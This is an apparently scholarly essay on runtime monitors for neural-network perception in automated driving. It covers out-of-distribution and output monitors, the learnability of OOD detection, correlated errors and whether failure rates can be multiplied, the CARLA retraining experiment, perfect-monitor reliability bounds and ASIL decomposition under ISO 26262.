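| Test images | Wrong | Wrong, rejected by OOD monitor | Right, rejected by OOD monitor | Wrong, rejected by OMS monitor |
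|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 202 | 41 | 150 | 40 |
| Gaussian noise, small | 319 | 319 | 679 | 39 |
| Gaussian noise, large | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 |
| Fog, large | 293 | 281 | 666 | 80 |
| Frosted blur, small | 272 | 52 | 144 | 49 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 |
| Frosted blur, large | 407 | 284 | 433 | 83 |

Gaussian noise resembles the grain of a bad camera sensor. With light noise, the OOD monitor caught all 319 errors, but it rejected 998 of 1,000 images, including 679 that the network had answered correctly. Rejecting nearly every image is sensible with heavy noise, where the network was wrong four times out of five.

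Heavy artificial fog led to a similar result, with the monitor rejecting 666 of the 707 images that the network still got right. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare in practice. Whether they are right depends on the vehicle and the climate, since a car in a foggy region would lose its detector for whole mornings.

Medium frosted-glass blur almost doubled the network's errors compared with the uncorrupted images. The network was wrong on 386 images, more than a third of the total, but the OOD monitor caught only 60 of these errors. It rejected 194 images in all, almost the same as the 191 it rejected without any corruption, probably because this blur leaves brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges close to their usual values.

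The OOD monitor's limits come from ordinary images, so nobody had to list dangerous ones to set them. But the monitor still has something like a fault model, because someone chose its four properties, and that choice determines which kinds of trouble it can detect. Noise, for instance, changes the amount of edges and the variety of pixel values. An engineer could add a fifth property that reveals frosted glass, but only after thinking of that hazard. The pedestrian carrying a sheet of cardboard would probably leave all four properties unchanged.

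The OMS monitor had no such list of image properties, but it missed most errors on noisy images. It caught 39 of 319 errors at the lowest noise level and 47 of 816 at the highest. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on values calculated by the network, and whatever disturbs the network can disturb those values too. They recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and passing the rest to the OMS monitor. This helps with noise, but much less with medium frosted blur, where the two monitors together caught 112 of 386 errors.

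### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin and colleagues argue that even a perfect OOD monitor could not reliably tell when the network is wrong, because it detects unfamiliar inputs rather than errors. It would reduce availability by rejecting unfamiliar images that the network handles correctly, and it would dangerously accept familiar images that the network misreads.

It's also unclear where unfamiliarity begins. Guérin and colleagues brightened the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network classified 93.7 percent of the original pictures correctly, then 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent as the brightness increased. These figures don't show at what point the pictures stop being familiar. But for any labelled picture, we can check whether the network's answer is right.

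To test the argument, the researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector. They knew which test images came from outside the familiar set, so they could reject all of them. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine kinds of unfamiliar ones and ran every pairing on two networks, which gave 54 tests. Some of the unfamiliar images showed objects from unknown classes, some had altered brightness, blur or coarse pixels, and some were adversarial attacks.

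The perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most tests with unknown classes, because the network made those errors on familiar images. Unknown classes should be the easiest case, because the network has no correct label to give and every rejection is therefore justified. With altered pictures and attacks, the detector missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

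The figure for unknown classes depends heavily on the share of unfamiliar images in the test. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3 percent of familiar images and on every image of an unknown class. If the test has 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar images, the network makes 630 errors on the familiar ones and 10,000 on the unfamiliar ones, and a perfect OOD detector catches 94 percent of all the errors. If only 100 images in 10,000 are unfamiliar, the network makes 624 errors on familiar images and 100 on unfamiliar ones, and the same detector catches 14 percent. A car mostly encounters familiar scenes, so a test with equal numbers of both can make the detector look much more useful than it would be on the road.

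Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The box monitor caught clearly more of the network's errors than the others but did not stand out in the usual test of detecting unfamiliar images. An engineer who relied on that test could therefore choose the wrong monitor. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitor thresholds, uses the same standard as Guérin and colleagues, by which a good monitor rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

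OOD detection can still be worthwhile, because an unfamiliar input is a reason for caution. But it can't replace a test of whether the network is right, and we can infer little about the remaining errors from a high score for detecting unfamiliar images.

### When a monitor can learn what is unfamiliar

Engineers can train an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector on as many familiar images as they like, but the unfamiliar ones it will encounter aren't available yet. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked under which conditions a detector can still learn its task, and they extended their results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

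They call the task learnable if some algorithm comes ever closer to the best possible detector of the type considered as the number of training examples grows. The same algorithm must succeed for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the assumptions allow. If π is the share of unfamiliar inputs in operation, the quantity to minimise is:

risk = (1 − π) × error on familiar inputs + π × error on unfamiliar inputs

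Their first impossibility result covers the unrestricted case, where the same input can come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar images. For example, dense spray could appear in 10 percent of familiar images and 20 percent of unfamiliar ones, with the detector unable to tell which group a spray image came from.

- If 1 percent of all inputs are unfamiliar, 10,000 images include 990 familiar ones with spray and 20 unfamiliar ones, so accepting spray is better.
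- If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, the numbers are 500 and 1,000, so rejecting spray is better.

The training images are all familiar and contain no information about which case applies. More of them wouldn't help.

The second result is that the task can be unlearnable even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. This holds when the detectors under consideration have limited complexity, each input could be rejected by at least one of them, and there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept. Ordinary neural networks generally have limited complexity in this sense. The task is difficult because there are always gaps between the training examples, and the examples don't determine whether an input in a gap is familiar.

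Fang and colleagues show that, for a standard type of network, learning is possible in the non-overlapping case exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee has little practical value.

Fang and colleagues also found cases where OOD detection is learnable. In some settings, such as when engineers work with a few fixed datasets, there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar data. The task is then learnable if one detector can do nearly as well as possible on the familiar inputs and on every permitted kind of unfamiliar input at once. Images that differ clearly from the training data in both content and style can satisfy such conditions. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a universal OOD detector and that different situations need different algorithms.

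Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. They proved that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough to make OOD detection learnable, even if the detector may be arbitrarily complex. They also showed that it becomes learnable if a known minimum distance τ separates the two kinds of input.

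In that case, any input within a distance τ of a training example must be familiar, so the detector accepts those inputs and rejects all others. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, engineers can calculate beforehand how many examples are enough. Without that limit, the algorithm still finishes with a good detector, but nobody can say in advance how much data it will need.

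The number of examples required can be enormous. Suppose the detector uses the four image properties from the runway experiment, each scaled from 0 to 1, and τ is slightly more than 0.2. A grid with cells 0.1 wide has 10,000 cells, and any two points in the same cell are at most 0.2 apart, so one example in each cell would be enough. The same grid over the 10,000 pixels of a tiny grey image has 10^10,000 cells. Real images fill only a tiny part of that space, but nobody has described which part.

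Using fewer properties makes learning feasible but can make unfamiliar images harder to tell apart from familiar ones. Images with medium frosted blur set off the OOD monitor no more often than clean ones, so many of them must resemble familiar images in those four properties. The internal features of a well-trained network may separate the two groups better, and many practical detectors use them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such detectors may do well because real data and the usual benchmarks have favourable properties. An engineer who wants a guarantee still has to show that data from the road has those properties too.

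All these theorems concern unfamiliar inputs. If a detector met every condition, the network's errors on familiar images would remain.

### Monitors that engineers can read

Some newer monitors are meant to show engineers why an output is suspect. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) describe a monitor that predicts errors from conditions such as weather, type of road, time of day, brightness and contrast. It groups images taken in similar conditions and learns a rule for each group about whether the detector is reliable there. The monitor uses fuzzy logic, so an image can partly belong to a group.

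The researchers applied the monitor to a large version of YOLOv5 on BDD100K, a public collection of driving images, using 6,127 images for training and 2,626 for validation. It formed ten groups and classified two as unreliable. One consisted of dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. An engineer can read such a rule, check it against example pictures and exclude the condition from the ODD, which isn't possible with the boxes in a network's last layer.

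The monitor did poorly as an alarm. The researchers removed images with the excluded conditions and tested the monitor on the remaining 87 percent of the validation images. The detector missed at least one object in about 414 of every 1,000 images. The monitor rejected 17.5 of these 414, or 4 percent, and another 14.5 images in which the detector had missed nothing. Slightly more than half of its alarms were therefore justified, but it raised only 32 per 1,000 images.

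The researchers then counted only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. There were about 5 per 1,000 images, and the monitor caught none of them while rejecting 32 other images. A neural network used as a monitor caught most of the dangerous misses but rejected 769 harmless images per 1,000. Neither monitor would be acceptable in a car. The test is also very small, with only about 11 images containing dangerous misses.

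Salvi and colleagues' monitor reduced availability only slightly, but it had the smallest safety gain in both comparisons, contrary to their claim that it improved safety more than other monitors. They attribute the small gain to the operational design domain (ODD), which had already excluded the worst conditions and left little room for improvement. That explanation is hard to reconcile with missed objects in two-fifths of the remaining images, although most of those misses were harmless.

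The figures in this comparison are also inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but in the test of all missed objects the total ranges from 396 to 475 per 1,000. Either some of the figures are wrong or the monitors were not all tested on the same images.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) instead look for readable features inside their network, which locates the four corners of a runway. They break the network's internal values down into 512 recurring patterns, of which only eight are active in any small patch of the image. The images come from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. Patterns that are about equally common in all four, such as a runway edge, count as content, while those concentrated in some of them,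 such as the texture of a particular simulator, count as style.

The monitor then checks whether enough useful patterns are active. It needs only 34 of the 512 patterns, and an engineer can look at the image patches that activate each one. Its AUROC was 0.96, meaning that given a random acceptable image and a random unacceptable one, it ranks them correctly 96 percent of the time.

This looks much better than the box monitor's result, but the task was easier. The unacceptable images were crops in which all four corners of the runway lay outside the picture. The test therefore measured whether the monitor can recognise that the runway is missing, not whether it can recognise that the network has misplaced a visible one. Misplacement matters because, according to Valentin and colleagues, errors above two pixels can shift the aircraft's calculated position by hundreds of metres. The network's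 median error was 1.9 pixels, so about half of the test images came close to that limit or exceeded it.

The split between content and style doesn't yet predict accuracy either. The network relied on content patterns for 82 percent of its result. A second network, trained from scratch, relied on them for nearly as much, 80 percent, but its median error was 3.2 pixels. A reviewer can learn from the patterns what the network responds to, but would have to measure its accuracy separately.

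A more modest approach is to record how often the network fails in each kind of situation. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD by conditions such as rain, wind and time of day. Three conditions with two values each give eight situations, and each has its own estimate of the failure rate. If the car estimates a 70 percent probability that it is raining, an observed failure counts as 0.7 of a failure in rain and 0.3 in dry weather.

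The method also calculates the uncertainty of each estimate, which with the usual settings is 2 / (n + 2) after n observations. It is 0.0002 after 10,000 observations on clear days and 0.2 after eight on rainy nights. A single failure rate for the whole ODD would hide this difference. Herd and colleagues applied the method to a newer YOLO detector and found weaknesses and gaps in the data that a global rate concealed. But they assume a constant failure rate within each situation. The method can estimate how often the detector misses a person on a rainy night, but it can't identify the images in which that happens.

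## Can the failure rates of the component and its monitor be multiplied?

Suppose a learned component makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is any situation in which it has to respond correctly, and its monitor misses one error in 100. If engineers measured the monitor on the errors this particular component makes, the two rates can be multiplied, and harm follows once in 100,000 demands. If the 1 in 100 is an average over all situations, or comes from a test with an older version of the component, the true rate of harm can be many times higher.

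### Why engineers want to multiply

To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in N demands, engineers need to test it on about 3N demands without a failure.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, worked out what this means for cars. German drivers in 2019 covered at least 250 million kilometres per fatal accident. The most lenient target allows perception errors to cause one fatal accident per 5 billion kilometres, and testing this directly would take about 15 billion kilometres without such an accident. If two independent subsystems can each prevent the accident, each may fail once per roughly 71,000 kilometres, and about 261,000 failure-free kilometres for each subsystem would be enough to show that they meet the target.

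Engineers have used this argument for real systems. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) describes discussions with engineers who were licensing a protection system with two software channels. The system had to fail no more than once in a million demands. The engineers assigned the channels failure rates of one in 10,000 and one in 100, and multiplied them to reach the target. They expected some dependence between the channels but thought both figures were cautious enough to make up for it. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that nobody had measured the caution or the dependence, so the engineers could not know whether the caution was enough.

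Mobileye's researchers make a similar assumption in the paper that introduced RSS, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their target for accidents caused by failures such as sensing errors is one per billion hours, which would take more than a billion hours of driving to test directly. To avoid a test that long, they assume that the errors of different sensing systems are approximately independent, treating missed objects and false detections separately. They also note that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar.

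### Situations that are hard for both

In 1989, Littlewood and Miller published a model that shows what multiplication leaves out. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, restate the result:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A, the difficulty of a demand for A, is the probability that a program developed in A's way would fail on it, and θ_B is the same for B. The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B.

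Take the component and monitor from the opening example, and suppose that 1 percent of demands occur on rainy nights. The monitor is "blind" on a demand if it would miss an error there. The numbers are invented:

| | Rainy nights | Other situations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Component errors | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Demands on which the monitor is blind | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
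| Errors that the monitor misses | 250 | 2.5 | about 253 |

As before, the component errs once in 1,000 demands and the monitor would miss an error on one in 100. Multiplying these rates predicts 10 missed errors per million demands, but the table shows 253. In the formula, the product is 0.00001 and the covariance is about 0.00024, so the covariance, which multiplication leaves out, accounts for almost all the missed errors.

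If the engineers had tested the monitor on the component's own errors, they would have found that it misses about a quarter of them. Multiplying that share by the component's error rate gives the correct rate of undetected errors. But they would first have to collect enough real errors, which takes longer the better the component is.

The covariance can also be negative. If the monitor's 10,000 blind demands all lay outside rainy nights, it would miss only about 5 errors per million, half of what multiplication predicts. A radar that works well in the dark could help a camera in this way. Littlewood and Povyakalo consider it an open question whether developers can make two channels different enough to achieve this in practice. Even if they can, they are unlikely to be certain they have succeeded with a particular pair.

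If the same method produces both channels, each demand is equally hard for both, so the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative. Experiments from the 1980s and 1990s, in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, also tended to find more joint failures than independence would predict, though a second program still helped on average.

Even a small doubt about independence is expensive. Littlewood and Povyakalo assume that an assessor is, say, 90 percent sure that joint failures are no more frequent than under independence. In the remaining 10 percent, the assessor has to allow for the worst case, where the second channel adds nothing. For the component and monitor above, this gives:

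0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00011

The assessor can then claim one harmful failure in about 9,200 demands instead of one in 100,000. Testing the whole system can reduce the doubt. For two channels that fail once in 10,000 and once in 1,000 demands, a claim of one joint failure in a million demands requires 43,667 failure-free demands if the doubt is 10 percent, but only 1,055 if it is 1 percent.

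### How often neural networks make the same mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten characters, small photographs and three-dimensional digits. They varied the training data, the architecture and the starting weights. Even between the most different networks, the correlation of errors was close to 0.60, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the networks always fail together.

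For two networks that each fail with probability p, a correlation ρ gives:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each network is wrong on 1 percent of images and ρ is 0.60, both are wrong on about 0.6 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.01 percent. The second network removes 40 percent of the harmful errors, which is useful but far less than the 99 percent expected if the failure rates could be multiplied.

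The researchers also trained networks to make different errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to save as much test data as hoped. These were small academic datasets, so 0.60 is not an estimate for road perception. The experiments do show that networks with separate data and designs can still make correlated errors.

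Better models may not solve this either. The evidence comes from language models:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3.
- In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time in one collection of tests. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often in their errors.
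- *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors grow more similar as models become more capable, after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces.

Language models' errors have tended to become more similar as the models improve. Pedestrian detectors may behave differently, but an engineer who expects two networks' errors to become less similar as both improve would need evidence for it.

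Different sensors help, as long as nothing upstream or downstream connects their errors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies faults of cameras, lidar and radar, notes that a radar can keep measuring distance when the sun blinds a camera. But regardless of how hard the scene is, a software fault can freeze or delay the data before the system combines them, and a calibration fault can shift the positions of objects while every sensor still appears to work normally.

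Some developers try to test independence instead of assuming it. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) describes two camera channels for driverless freight trains. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and don't communicate with each other. Bad weather can still affect both, but at least one channel is expected to detect it and report a fault. For all other conditions, the assessment tests whether the two channels' misclassifications are statistically independent before multiplying their failure rates.

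This is a much better argument than asserting independence, but the test is weakest for the rarest errors. To show directly that both channels fail together less than once in 100,000 demands, engineers would need about 300,000 demands without a joint failure, which is the long test they wanted to avoid by multiplying the two failure rates.

### The driver that improved and the monitor that got worse

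Even a correctly measured coverage figure can go out of date when the component is retrained, although the monitor hasn't changed. Suppose a developer measures how many of the component's hazardous situations the monitor handles, then retrains the component and measures only its new error rate. The developer can't assume that the old coverage figure still applies.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A single neural network drove the car, using camera images to control steering and braking. They saved the network at five stages of training and paired each version with the same monitor, which used no machine learning. The monitor compared two successive readings from a simulated lidar to estimate how fast objects were approaching, and braked if the car would otherwise be unable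 to stop in time.

The researchers combined 150 starting points, each with its own route, with four levels of traffic and four random variations, which gave 2,400 scenarios. The easiest level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles on the map. The other three doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles, or both.

Each test had two parts:

1. The network drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination.
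2. The simulator replayed the same drive with the monitor active. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash.

The second rule kept the two drives comparable. If a false alarm had slowed the car early, the car might never have met the hazard the researchers wanted to test. Two seconds was enough because the car's top speed was 50 km/h.

The table gives the results at the easiest level, converted to crashes per 100 kilometres.

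| Training stage | Crashes without the monitor | Monitor coverage | Crashes with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 76% | 22.8 |
| 2 | 50 | 76% | 12.0 |
| 3 | 66 | 69% | 20.5 |
| 4 | 54 | 72% | 15.1 |
| 5 | 29 | 57% | 12.5 |

The monitor prevented more than half of the crashes at every stage. But between stages 2 and 5, the driver's performance without the monitor improved by 42 percent, while its performance with the monitor got slightly worse.

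At stage 2, the monitor would have prevented 38 of the driver's 50 crashes. At stage 5, it would have prevented about 16 or 17 of 29. Training had therefore removed more than 20 crashes that the monitor could have prevented anyway, but had not reduced the number that it couldn't prevent.

The effect was stronger with twice as many vehicles. The driver alone had 26 percent fewer crashes at stage 5 than at stage 2, but the car with the monitor had 18 percent more. Averaged over the four traffic levels, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who combined the new driver's crash rate with the monitor's old coverage would have predicted 0.107, which is 39 percent too low.

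The increase at the easiest level is small and might not mean much alone, but crashes with the monitor rose at all four levels. The car with the monitor was still safer at stage 5 than at stage 1 in every kind of traffic, so training helped overall. A driver that handles all the easy hazards leaves only hard ones to the monitor, so coverage can fall while the car becomes safer, and it is a mistake to assume that coverage stays the same.

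Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can exist, but don't claim that it is common in real cars. Their simulated driver was still crashing about every two to three and a half kilometres at the end, so its errors may have little in common with those of a mature system. The experiment let the monitor prevent crashes but didn't include any it might cause, such as when a car brakes so hard that another hits it from behind. It also counted a collision with a fence at walking pace the same as one with a group of pedestrians at full speed. Terrosi and colleagues call for repeated training runs with better drivers to find out how often the effect occurs.

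They also ask whether the effect would be stronger if developers trained the driver on the monitor's alarms. Developers might naturally do this because every alarm marks a possible mistake, but the driver would then learn mainly to avoid hazards the monitor already recognises.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers therefore have to assess the component and monitor together after every change to the component. Separate tests would be much cheaper, and would most benefit companies that retrain their networks often.

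### A monitor that may be perfect

Multiplying the failure rates is safe for one kind of monitor. Littlewood and Rushby found it while working on a problem from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. One of them helped assess the station's protection system in the early 1990s.

Sizewell B has two systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults, so the requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler. It might have no design faults, and an assessor could try to estimate the probability that it has none.

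Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if no design fault will ever make it fail. Only critical failures count, such as not shutting down a reactor when necessary, so a perfect channel may still deviate from some detail of its specification. A channel may also be imperfect despite following its specification exactly, if the specification is wrong. The definition excludes failures from worn-out hardware, which engineers can add to the calculation separately.

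Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. The proof has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails on the demand and B is imperfect. If A works, or if B is perfect, at least one channel responds correctly.
2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail, so assume the worst, that it fails every time A does.
3. B either has a design fault or it doesn't, and this is the same for every demand. It gives no information about whether A will fail on the present one, so the two probabilities multiply.

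The result is:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the last step with two urns. The first holds a ball for each demand the system could receive, coloured black if A fails on that demand. The second holds a ball for each program that B's developers could have written, coloured black if that program is faulty. Drawing a ball from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

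This reasoning does not hold for two ordinary channels. If B fails on a demand, the demand is probably a hard one, so A is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking whether B has any fault at all, rather than whether it fails on a particular demand.

The opening example can be corrected by replacing the monitor's miss rate with the probability that the monitor has any critical design fault. If that probability is 1 in 100 and the component fails once in 1,000 demands, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The figures are the same as before, but 1 in 100 is now much harder to achieve, because a monitor that misses one error in 100 certainly has such a fault.

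The bound also protects against the effect in the CARLA experiment. A perfect monitor has full coverage whatever the component does, so retraining the component can't reduce that coverage. If the component improves, so does the bound. Such a bound would be very valuable for networks that change often.

In practice, nobody knows either probability exactly, and the estimates can depend on each other. For example, assessors who see A fail in a test may begin to doubt whether the developers understood the requirements, which would affect B as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both channels:

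P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They suggest 0.00001 for C, in line with a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend. The example then gives 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, assumes a chance of only 1 in 1,000 that the simple channel is imperfect and gets 0.000011. Improving the monitor further hardly helps, because common causes already account for most of that figure.

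The formula for a monitor that watches a continuously running system is similar, with a term M for failures of anything the two channels share, such as a sensor. Littlewood and Rushby think the probability that a small, thoroughly verified channel is imperfect could credibly be between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. They admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities, so these figures are informed judgements.

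### Can a learned monitor qualify?

A learned monitor can't reasonably claim to be perfect. Every learned monitor with published results in the experiments described earlier missed some errors. Once engineers have seen a single critical miss, the probability of imperfection is 1, and the bound becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × 1

The monitor then gets no credit. It may still prevent many accidents, as the one in CARLA did, but engineers have to measure its benefit together with the component.

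Zhao and colleagues point out that a long run of tests without failures is weak evidence that a learned monitor is perfect, because a monitor that fails extremely rarely would produce the same record. They suggest a less demanding standard called quasi-perfection, where the monitor's probability of failure is so small that it would probably never fail in the life of the whole fleet. For a reactor with about 100 demands in 50 years, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand gives a 99 percent chance of no failure in that period.

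Cars need much better monitors than this because there are so many cars. If a million cars each depend on the monitor once a year for 15 years, that makes 15 million demands. A 99 percent chance that the monitor never fails then requires a failure rate below about one in 1.5 billion demands. Confirming that rate by testing would take about 4.5 billion demands without a failure, and developers might have to start again after retraining the monitor.

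For a simple program, engineers can replace most of that testing with analysis, because they can follow what the program does in every case. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider such near-complete understanding infeasible for machine learning. If they are right, a learned monitor has neither route to a claim of perfection.

A safety cage that uses learned perception is a harder case. Engineers may be able to prove that the cage's program is correct, but Littlewood and Rushby apply their definition to the whole channel, including its sensors. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby set out the position that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model of the world built by learned perception.

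The cage is still worth having if engineers count perception as a shared part. Suppose a learned planner makes a dangerous decision once in 1,000 demands, perception makes a dangerous error once in 10,000, and the cage's program has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect:

0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00011

Without the cage, the rate would be about 0.0011, so the cage makes the car ten times safer, entirely by stopping bad decisions. Even a perfect program couldn't push the rate below 0.0001, because perception errors alone account for that much.

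Bansal and colleagues' lidar check comes closer to qualifying, because it detects obstacles by geometry and senses the road independently. Engineers could try to show that its program is perfect for stationary, upright obstacles in clear weather below a certain speed. But avoiding machine learning isn't enough, since the monitor in CARLA was also a conventional lidar program and failed to prevent between a quarter and almost half of the crashes.

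A monitor can also work exactly as its designers intended and still be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls in 1997. A monitor that checked the plausibility of data from one of the aircraft's electronic buses treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign that the bus had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

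The program had no bug, but its designers had chosen a sign of failure that was unreliable in a stall. How well such a sign matches the real event varies by situation, so Littlewood and Rushby argue that engineers have to measure the match as a reliability and can't call it perfect. The same applies to "a lidar point in the safe zone" as a sign of an obstacle, since spray can produce a point where there is nothing and a dark surface may produce no point. Engineers can multiply the two failure rates with confidence only in conditions where the match is practically certain.

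A monitor can also fail because of how it connects to the rest of the system. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The main fuel computer was generating the right commands but couldn't send them. A separate monitor could warn of low fuel, but the warning system discarded its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. The logic for determining whether a computer was healthy therefore also disabled the monitor. In the formula, this kind of error belongs in the shared term, which a better monitor does not reduce.

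### Splitting an ASIL

ISO 26262 accounts for a second safeguard through ASIL decomposition, which part 9 of the standard covers together with the analysis of dependent failures (ISO, 2018). Engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, each of which has to achieve the safety goal independently (*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2019). Each may then have a lower ASIL than the original.

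No Magic, a maker of modelling software for engineers, lists the permitted combinations in its documentation:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| ASIL C | B + A, or C + QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels of the two parts always add up to the original level. This resembles multiplying failure rates, since multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents. But for software, an ASIL doesn't correspond to a measured failure rate.

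The split also depends on engineers assigning the two requirements to sufficiently independent parts. If they can't, both parts keep the original ASIL. Engineers have to look for common causes of failure and for failures that spread from one part to the other. exida's *iso 26262 independence and related terms* quotes the 2011 edition, which uses "interference" for a failure that spreads from a part with a low ASIL, or none, to one with a higher ASIL.

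This analysis was designed around malfunctions. A dark road can also be a common cause, making both a camera network and its learned monitor miss a pedestrian without anything malfunctioning. *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019), an earlier abstract of the same 2019 paper, proposes extending the analysis to such technological shortcomings. Without this extension, two parts could be judged independent and still fail on the same images.

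The D + QM split most closely matches the possibly perfect monitor. The monitor must meet ASIL D in full, while the learned component needs only ordinary quality management. Littlewood and Rushby note a similar idea in aviation guidelines, which allow a system that needs Level A, the highest level of assurance, to combine a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor.

Some researchers see decomposition as a practical way to use neural networks in safety-critical functions. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor, built from a formal specification and verified to a level such as ASIL B. The monitor would detect the component's failures and trigger a safe state.

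The levels in this example don't work for a component that is hard to verify, because a monitor with ASIL B needs a component that also has ASIL B to make up ASIL D. A developer who can't verify the network to ASIL B has to build the monitor to ASIL D. The monitor would also need to recognise every failure that violates the safety goal, and checking the network's outputs against a formal specification can't reveal a pedestrian who is missing from them.

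The QM rating is controversial for another reason. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers often treat QM components as harmless and leave them out of safety analysis. The researchers work at the chip maker Qualcomm, and their example is a feature for hands-free driving on motorways.

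In this example, a learned component must recognise whether the car is on a suitable road. The car is on an ordinary road next to a motorway, but the component locates it on the motorway and offers the feature. If the driver accepts, the car may leave its lane and hit something. The analysis under ISO 26262 gives S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, so the function is rated QM. The researchers also note in their table that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe.

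Under ISO 21448, the same scenario needs further assessment because someone could be hurt and the driver might not be able to prevent it. Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that every AI perception component needs this assessment, even one rated QM. If the assessment finds a hazard, they want developers to follow ISO/PAS 8800 as well.

The second line of defence in the example is a human driver, but the argument also applies to technical monitors, perhaps more strongly. A driver who trusts the car's offer depends on the component that made the error, just as a cage does when it gets its distances from the network it guards.

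Defenders of the QM rating can correctly reply that the component's quality doesn't matter if the monitor achieves the safety goal by itself, which is the case the D + QM split is meant for. But then the monitor has to be good enough for any component, including the next version. A developer who treats the network as QM may feel free to retrain it without repeating the safety analysis. In CARLA, that would have meant relying on a coverage of about 75 percent when the monitor prevented fewer than 60 percent of the new driver's crashes.

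## Is there a safe action when the monitor raises an alarm?

No single action is safe in every situation, and sometimes an alarm comes too late for the best one available. When an E-Gas monitor detects too much torque, it can limit engine power, which is nearly always acceptable. When a monitor suspects that a pedestrian detector is wrong, the car is still moving among other road users, and every response carries some risk:

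- Hard braking can make the driver behind crash into the car.
- Stopping in lane on a motorway leaves an obstacle in fast traffic.
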